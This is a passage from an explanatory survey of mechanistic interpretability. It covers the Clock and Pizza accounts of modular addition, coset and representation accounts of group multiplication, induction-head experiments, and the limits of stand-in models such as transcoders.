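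logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1.

The two procedures give different results for 9 + 3. On the dial with k = 1, 9 is at 270 degrees and 3 is at 90, so their vectors are (0, −1) and (0, 1). The Clock's formulas give a cosine of 0·0 − (−1)·1 = 1 and a sine of (−1)·0 + 0·1 = 0, which is the position of 12, the right answer. The Pizza's average is (0, 0), which has no direction. The vectors for 10 and 4 also average to (0, 0), although their sum on the dial is 2, so the two sums can't be distinguished using only the average at this frequency.

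Real networks use several frequencies, and two numbers that cancel on one circle may not cancel on another. The 12-hour dial is an especially bad case, because 9 and 3 cancel at every odd frequency, and 12 and 6 land on the same point at every even frequency. With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite. For p = 59, the pairs closest to opposite at k = 1 keep only 2.7% of the full signal there but 99.9% at k = 2. Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle in their constant-attention network had another circle at twice its frequency, though these extra circles contributed little to the final predictions.

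Zhong and colleagues checked the feed-forward layer's outputs for every possible input and established that the layer doubles the angle, but they did not explain how. To explain how, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, interpret the layer's ReLUs as performing numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate an integral.

### Telling the procedures apart in trained networks

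Zhong and colleagues derived two measures from the formulas. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in a's vector and in b's. Increasing either term of a sum x + y by the same amount has the same effect, but in a product xy the effect of increasing one factor depends on the size of the other. The Pizza adds the vectors, so it should score close to 100%, and the Clock, which multiplies them, should score lower. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the right answer's logit that remains among pairs with the same a − b. It should be low for the Pizza because its logits depend on that difference.

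| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The second measure is harder to interpret than the first. An exact Clock would give every right answer the same logit, so there would be no variation to divide up. The variation in the ordinary network must therefore come from imperfections that the Clock formula doesn't describe. Zhong and colleagues found that this variation depends unexpectedly on a + b, which they attribute to errors in the last step.

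They also tested both formulas directly on the constant-attention network, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have taken 75% as fairly good support for it. Although the Clock formula is wrong for this network, it fits this well because it differs from the Pizza formula only by the factor that depends on a − b.

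To see what determines the choice of procedure, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α · learned attention + (1 − α) · constant attention

The trained networks resembled the Pizza at low α and the Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks switched to the Clock at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks could also be hybrids, in which some circles work like the Pizza and others like the Clock. This comparison mainly shows that the operations available to a network affect which solution it learns, though changing an architecture in this way can also test whether a mechanism needs a particular part.

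These results cover only networks whose number vectors form nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met this criterion, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the procedures these networks use for later study. The criterion is strict, so some excluded networks may use slightly irregular circles. Even so, Nanda and colleagues' explanation of one network does not show how transformers in general do modular addition. That would require examining a sample of networks and reporting how many fit the explanation.

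### Representations or cosets?

A similar dispute concerns a harder task. The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

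Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that generalises the Clock. It uses representations of a group, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrix for a can be a rotation by the angle wa, since multiplying two rotations adds their angles. In this algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate c. The score for c is the trace of this product (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c is the combination of a and b. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit. Every finite group has a limited list of basic representations, and a network can use any subset of them.

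Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. They argue that the networks sort rearrangements into cosets rather than multiplying matrices. One such coset is the set of all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5.

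A neuron can detect whether two rearrangements combine to move object 1 to position 5. If the first moves object 1 to position m, and the second moves whatever is at position n to position 5, the combination does this only when m = n. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the value for n from the value for m. The result is zero exactly when m = n. The ReLU removes negative results, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. With such detectors for all 25 combinations of object and position, the network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

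Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. They also predicted that reversing the sign of one of a neuron's two inputs would disrupt the cancellation, and doing so reduced accuracy to 0%. They expected no harm from reversing both, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should let one neuron perform the function of two, and the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues argue that the representation account doesn't predict this last result.

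They also reinterpreted much of the earlier evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the network's logits correlate with traces of representations. The number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the same traces, so this finding can't distinguish the two accounts.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested both accounts on 100 new networks trained on S5. In every network, the neurons were built from entries of representation matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and were nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues then tested whether either account was complete enough to prove that a network is accurate.

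They build an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, then calculate how far its logits could differ from the real network's. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the difference between the two networks could change that lead by at most 4, the right answer must also have the highest logit in the real network. The proportion of inputs that pass this check is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. An incomplete explanation gives a low guarantee because the calculation must use the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify.

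The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, although the networks' true average accuracy was 100%. The representation account gave no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLUs multiply matrices. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed a third account that combines the two. In one representation, each rearrangement of four objects permutes the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron's weight for a given rearrangement is the position of one corner along a fixed direction after the move. The corner can land in only four places, so the weight takes at most four values, each shared by a whole coset. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron with both of the earlier properties has this form.

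The combined account also explains the previously puzzling finding that networks trained on S5 learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The mechanism needs a neuron for every pair of points in the smallest set that the group permutes. That set has five points in the first representation and ten in the second, so the first needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100.

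The guarantees from this detailed account averaged 50%, but they were close to 100% for about half of the 100 networks and close to 0% for the rest. The account's fit varied this much even though all the networks had the same architecture and task and differed only in their random starting points. Many of the networks it didn't fit had visible irregularities. In some, a direction that should be the same for all the neurons in a circuit varied between them, and in others some of the required pairs were missing.

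Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account was false. The results went in the same direction as before, so the original results are weaker evidence for cosets than they first seemed. A guarantee of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation either, since the worst-case assumptions behind it may be too severe, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

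*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a two-layer network increases a quantity defined by the group's representations. This helps explain why representations appear in the weights. Both sides already agree that they appear, so the proof doesn't settle the disagreement about how the network uses them.

### One algorithm at a more abstract level

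McCracken and colleagues propose that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if p is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders after division by those factors determine its remainder after division by p. Since 12 = 3 × 4, a network could add 9 and 7 on the dial by finding that the sum leaves remainder 1 after division by 3 and 0 after division by 4, which is true of only one number on the dial, 4.

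This can't work exactly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors other than 1. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. At frequency 17, the neighbours of c are c − 7 and c + 7, and at frequency 3 they are c − 20 and c + 20. A neuron at one frequency responds to a range of neighbours, which narrows down the answer, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate. In their mathematical model, the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p, and the counts from trained networks followed a logarithmic curve too.

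They tested the account on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In nearly all one-layer networks, the input to a feed-forward neuron was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, although replacements in the later layers of transformers also had to include waves in a + b. When p was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

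However, the abstract algorithm requires only that a network use a modest number of frequencies and have neurons that respond to neighbouring numbers. Many procedures meet these requirements, so finding that every network fits the abstract algorithm is weaker evidence than finding that they all fit the Pizza's formula. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a method of exploring connected points, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

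*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally at all. The inputs to the feed-forward neurons at one frequency would form a circle, with one point for each sum, if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if it had only added the vectors. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one labelled Clock and one Pizza, and found a disc in both. They then trained hundreds more networks and found that constant and ordinary attention produced very similar distributions of neurons. A network that received the two vectors side by side, rather than added together, produced a torus instead.

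There is strong evidence that the two kinds of network share a first step, but not that they are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures on every possible input and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. Yet the two groups were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, on a scale where identical groups are 0 apart and the constant-attention and side-by-side networks are 1.35 apart. They call the 0.78 distance small in the text but label it a very strong difference in their table. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a wave in a + b, which they interpret as weak multiplication by attention. Networks labelled Clock may therefore be Pizza-like networks with some multiplication added.

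Papers from 2026 use both descriptions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still explains Nanda and colleagues' network as a Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that the task has several algorithmic solutions, and McCracken and colleagues with unifying them. It also re-examines an earlier study's finding that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike networks trained on addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. According to the paper, the difference in frequencies, and so the apparent difference between algorithms, comes from listing the numbers in their usual order instead of by exponent.

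Whether two networks count as having the same mechanism therefore depends partly on what a researcher wants to predict. The approximate remainder theorem is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p, but not to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. When Zhong and colleagues left their networks with a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the other network's did not depend on a − b. Predicting that difference requires the factor that distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock.

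## Removing or adding the part that a mechanism needs

Zhong and colleagues changed how networks did modular addition by mixing constant and ordinary attention. Researchers can use such changes in architecture to test whether a mechanism produces a behaviour. A network trained without a part that the mechanism needs can't use the mechanism, so it should do worse on the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. Adding a part that makes the mechanism easier to implement should improve performance. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns induction heads, which Gibson and colleagues found in some of their networks trained on Markov chains.

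### How an induction head works

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A B occurred earlier in the text and the current token is A, the head raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give an example from the first paragraph of Harry Potter. Once a model has formed induction heads, it gets better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

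The usual form takes two attention layers. Suppose the text is A B C A. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it:

| Position | Token | Added by the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |

In the second layer, the induction head's query at position 4 matches the label "preceded by A". Only position 2 has this label, so the head attends there and copies B to the output. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

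A single ordinary layer lacks the labels. An attention score depends only on the current token and the token it is compared with, and B has the same key whatever came before it. Without position information, a one-layer network would therefore give the same output for A B C A and B A C A, although the answer is B in the first and C in the second. Position information lets a head attend a fixed distance back, but the distance to the earlier A varies.

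Olsson and colleagues also found signs of a second route in GPT-2. In this route, one head attends to the earlier A and copies its position, and a second head uses that position to attend to the next token, B. This route also needs two layers, so comparing one-layer with two-layer networks can't distinguish the two routes.

### The smeared key

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much additional context helps a model predict text, which is broader than measuring how well it learns from examples of a task. They subtracted the model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A score of 0.4 means that the probability of the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position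 50. Induction heads formed in these models during the same period. The one-layer model never formed induction heads, and its score stayed low.

Olsson and colleagues considered this comparison weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. They therefore designed a smaller change that gives a single layer what it lacks. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

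new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If s is 0, the key at position 2 in the example is A's key. A head at position 4 can then match it and copy B without using an earlier layer.

The researchers made their predictions in advance. If induction heads were the main source of the improvement, it should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads were one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, the one-layer model did improve, and the two-layer model improved earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

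This is a much better comparison than one layer against two, because the change adds only one trainable number per head. It also helps with a confound raised in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which is that the abrupt change might happen when a model learns to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. A one-layer model has only one attention layer, so learning to combine layers can't explain its improvement. But a head could also use a smeared key for things other than induction, such as recognising two-token words, and some of the improvement might come from those.

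Olsson and colleagues rated this architectural evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. The smeared models they presented had one or two layers, while their largest ordinary model had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, but acknowledged that larger models could have other mechanisms or switch to them later in training.

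Later work confirmed the architectural part. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) tested a similar change, which also shifts the vectors a head copies. A single layer with this change learned induction perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer transformer with twice as many parameters.

### What impossibility proofs rule out

Even if a transformer can run an algorithm, training may not find it. But a proof that no network of a certain kind can run the algorithm rules it out for all such networks, however they are trained. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a short impossibility proof.

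They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has to find out one of them, but only he knows which. If only Alice can send a message, she has to send at least k bits, because she doesn't know which one he needs. A one-layer transformer that could do induction would let her send fewer. They write down a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a marker chosen by Bob. The marker is "?" before the bit he needs and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob needs the third, the sequence is

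0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?

The induction rule gives the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob needs.

A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all tokens. Alice can compute the weighted average over her own tokens and their total weight, and send Bob these two results. He adds the contribution of his markers and obtains the head's exact output, up to rounding. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, her message has at most Chmp bits, where C is a constant. Since this can't be less than k, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens,

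hmp ≥ (n − 1)/2C

A one-layer network has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of that length. The proof allows any functions for the queries, keys, values and final output, so a more elaborate feed-forward layer wouldn't help the one-layer network.

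However, the bound does not explain why Olsson and colleagues' one-layer model failed. Their small models had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. Heads times dimensions is 9,216, which is already above the minimum the theorem requires, at most about 4,096. The model may instead have failed because the solution is hard to find through training. Sanford and colleagues cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were difficult to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

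A network may be able to implement a mechanism even if no one has yet shown how. Earlier work had shown that three layers with one head each are enough for a version of induction that matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one, for every k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough. A researcher who had assumed that three layers were necessary would have wrongly ruled out this mechanism in two-layer networks.

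A transformer's number of layers also limits how many steps it can simulate one after another. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 different automata, which are machines that move between a finite number of states as they read. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. Simulating one step per layer would have required 100 layers, so these networks must have used another method.

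This argument doesn't rule out taking several steps per layer. Sixteen layers of seven steps each would cover a sequence of length 100, and with two symbols, each layer would have to distinguish only 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Liu and colleagues set such solutions aside because the required width grows too fast with sequence length, but it is still manageable at length 100. They didn't claim that the trained networks used the constructions in their proofs. They looked at only some attention patterns, which agreed with one of those constructions.

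They also proved a limit on transformers whose depth stays fixed as the sequence grows. For some automata, including one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, no such transformer works at every length if its width grows only polynomially and its precision logarithmically. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about circuits. The result rules out the fully parallel algorithm that Li and colleagues considered, but only for five or more objects. It also implies little about any fixed length, and shallow networks did learn the five-object task at length 100.

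Liu and colleagues also made the step-by-step algorithm possible for transformers by letting them write out each intermediate state and read it back, and by biasing their attention towards recent tokens. These networks kept perfect accuracy at parity on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of ones, whereas ordinary transformers failed on both. This supports the explanation that the ordinary networks count the ones and haven't learned what to do with unfamiliar counts. The researchers made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

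### Associative recall in transformers and state-space models

Comparisons between whole architectures change much more at once, so accuracy alone reveals little about which part matters. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, added interventions to such a comparison. Their main task was associative recall, in which the network reads pairs of keys and values and then a key, and has to give the matching value:

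A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can attend to any of them. A state-space model instead compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token. Several of these architectures also contain a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, using weights that don't depend on the tokens.

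Arora and colleagues trained small networks of seven architectures on prompts with 32 pairs. They changed the relevant key in the prompt so that the network could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activation at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring the activation at the value (the 3 in the example) brings back the right answer, the first layer must have stored the key there, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the query (the final key) is enough, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer as a percentage for the widest networks.

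| Architecture | Intact | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, use two-layer induction. Mamba and DeltaNet come fairly close in performance but do almost all of the computation in the first layer. We can't learn anything about BaseConv and H3 from the interventions because these models barely learned the task.

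To find out what Mamba needs, Arora and colleagues trained it with convolutions shorter than the standard four tokens. Mamba still learned the task with a window of two, but failed almost completely with a window of one or no convolution. Comparing windows of two and one is particularly useful because the smaller window keeps the convolution and removes only its access to the previous token, which is the same information that the smeared key supplies.

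Replacing Based's short convolution with a long one also reduced performance to near zero. A long convolution covers the previous token too and could in principle pass it on, so this solution may be hard to learn with a long convolution rather than impossible.

Interventions inside Mamba's layers showed that, in nine of the ten networks that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution carried information about the key to the next key rather than to the value. In the example, the position of F would receive information about both C and 3. Arora and colleagues still call this induction because the network first forms the association and then retrieves it, so their conclusion that Mamba does induction depends on a broad definition of the term.

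At F, a window of two covers only 3 and F, so a network with that window has to combine C and 3 somewhere else. The shortened network shows that Mamba can learn the task with access to one previous token, but this network can't be using the exact mechanism found in most of the standard ones.

On a second task, Associative Treecall, removing the convolution changed Mamba's mechanism. An artificial grammar generates the text, and related tokens need not be adjacent. An English analogue is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which should continue with "John". With its convolution, Mamba mostly retrieved the answer directly. Without any short convolution, it reached 93.4%, slightly more than Based (92.2%). Restoring activations at the value brought back most of this version's performance, so it had learned two-layer induction, much as a transformer does.

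The convolution matters to Mamba, but when it was missing on the second task, the network learned another mechanism and performed only slightly worse. A researcher who tested only that task might have concluded that the convolution hardly matters. It is less clear why the network learned a substitute on only one of the tasks. Besides having varying distances, the second task used 20 symbols instead of 8,192, and some pairings were more common than others, so the network could partly guess.

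### Ablating a part after training

Researchers can train a network without a part to test whether it can learn the behaviour in another way. They can also ablate the part after training, when the network has no chance to learn a replacement, to test whether the network relies on it. Olsson and colleagues considered ablation their strongest evidence. It showed that almost all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers, but they had no ablations for their large models.

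*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the effects of ablating induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The outputs of function-vector heads compactly encode the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. Because the two kinds overlap somewhat, Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest heads of one kind when ablating the other. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with examples about as much as ablating random heads did, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

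By Olsson and colleagues' own score, the result was the opposite in models above 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from using one term for two abilities. The smeared-key experiment is evidence about the drop in loss later in a text, but much weaker evidence about how large models learn a task from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and suggested that induction might help the function-vector mechanism develop. Ablating a trained model can't test this, because the mechanism has already developed. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested it by removing the incentive to learn induction instead of removing part of the model. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and left out of the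 loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

After 5,000 steps, the altered model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the general loss of training signal didn't cause the drop. By the end of training, the two main models were about equally good at tasks that need more than copying, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after two other countries and their capitals (19.5% and 20.6% on average over 34 tasks). When the examples never contained the right answer, the altered model did better (22.1% against 15.1%), perhaps partly because the ordinary model copies wrong answers from the examples.

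Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, so they don't seem to need the abrupt formation of strong induction heads. But the altered model had some weaker induction heads and could still repeat random sequences, though its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's at the end of training. This weak induction might be enough to help function-vector heads develop. The main results also come from one training run per condition.

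Other evidence also suggests that a network can need a component during learning but not afterwards. In a two-layer network that had learned induction, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) blocked the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output but left their effect on the second layer intact. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The same intervention on earlier versions of the network showed that these direct effects had helped before the induction heads formed.

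Ablation results can be hard to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, and every model could still predict repeated text to some extent. The ablation removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that repetition gave the intact model. Other heads may perform the same function, as the backup heads do in indirect object identification. Ablating far more heads doesn't solve the problem, because a large loss may not depend on which heads are removed. In GPT-Neo, removing a large random set of heads from the same layers eliminated 97.1% of the benefit.

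*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the first step of the mechanism more directly by ablating eight or nine previous-token heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. Accuracy on an artificial induction test fell to zero in two of the models and from 4.8% to 0.3% in the third. The two-layer account predicts these drops, but the intact models scored only between 1% and 4.8%, so there was little accuracy to lose. In the third model, ablating random heads also reduced accuracy, to 1.3%.

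Results from an altered architecture don't necessarily carry over to the original, even when both have induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one whose depth increased during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. At larger ablation fractions, removing induction heads worsened both learning from examples and Olsson and colleagues' score more in the two altered models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all three models.

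## Comparing with simplified stand-in models

A large network has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow them all. Some researchers build a simpler model that imitates the network, work out how the simpler model produces its answers, and treat the result as an explanation of the original. The explanation applies to the original only if the two models work the same way, so its reliability depends on how researchers test whether they do.

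### What overall agreement can hide

Suppose a stand-in gives the same answer as the network on 98% of ordinary inputs, but on only 50% of a rare class that makes up 2% of the data. Its overall agreement is

0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.970

If the stand-in had also matched the network on 98% of the rare class, overall agreement would have been 98%, one percentage point higher. That difference is easy to overlook, but if the rare class later makes up half of the data, agreement drops to 74%.

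Agreement on ordinary data is therefore evidence that the two models behave alike, but only weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Agreement on shifted data, which differs systematically from the data used to build the stand-in, is better evidence because procedures that match on familiar inputs often diverge elsewhere. It isn't conclusive, since two different procedures can agree on every input, as the two parity procedures do. Agreement under intervention is the most direct evidence about mechanism. To test for it, the researcher makes the same change inside both models and checks whether it has the same effects.

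### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested stand-ins on data that differed from the training data. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". They scored the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

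The first layer appeared to calculate how deeply nested each position was. The second layer's single attention head then used this depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified that head in three ways: keeping only the few directions in which its keys and queries varied most, replacing each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors, or giving all the attention to the highest-scoring token. They computed the directions and typical vectors from 1,000 training sequences.

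The simplified network, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose nesting pattern had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

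The errors help explain why. The simplified head often attended to a bracket whose depth was off by two. Its remaining directions clearly separated odd depths from even ones but lost some of the finer differences between depths, which seldom mattered for familiar patterns.

Giving all the attention to one token produced the opposite error, making the original model appear to generalise better than it does. This simplified version matched the original on everything except sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly more accurate.

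Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that behaved like an induction head. When they reduced it to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly.

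Shifted data did not always reveal a difference between the simplified model and the original network. Their agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. It was also no lower on a task in which the network had to use a verb in new combinations after seeing it only in isolation. A simplification seems to fail when handling the new data requires information that the simplification discarded, and researchers may not know in advance when that will happen.

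*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a later experiment that shows how this can happen. The researchers trained a small network to learn an easy feature and a hard one, then reduced its activations to their strongest directions. With only the top two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. How strongly a feature appears in the activations is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses it.

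### Transcoders and replacement models

For larger language models, researchers train the stand-in instead of deriving it by a fixed simplification. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder receives the same input as a feed-forward layer and learns to predict that layer's output. It is wider than the layer, but only a few of its units, called features, are active at once. A transcoder can replace the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs an activation that the network has already computed.

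*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built stand-ins from cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. The predicted output of the third layer, for example, is the sum of contributions from features in the first three layers. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises feature activity.

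Researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. The average error in predicting the feed-forward outputs was 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

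The full replacement model replaces every feed-forward layer's output with the transcoder's prediction and leaves attention running as usual. Errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, so they can build up. The research model and its replacement had the same most probable next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in image models, where performance held up when transcoders replaced only late layers but fell when they replaced every layer for the whole image.

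Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model to explain the answer to a single prompt. This model adds an error term to each predicted output, equal to the real output minus the prediction on that prompt. It also freezes the attention patterns and the numbers that the normalisation layers divide by at their values in the original run.

After these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Suppose a feed-forward layer outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8. The error term is 2, which brings the total to 10. If someone then changes an earlier activation, the layer's real output might fall to 4 and the transcoder's prediction only to 7. The error term stays at 2, so the local replacement model gives 9 instead of 4.

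When attention is frozen, one feature's effect on another equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. A feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of the invented National Digital Analytics Group after the letter N. The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and from those features to "DAG". A typical graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove its weak parts. This cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

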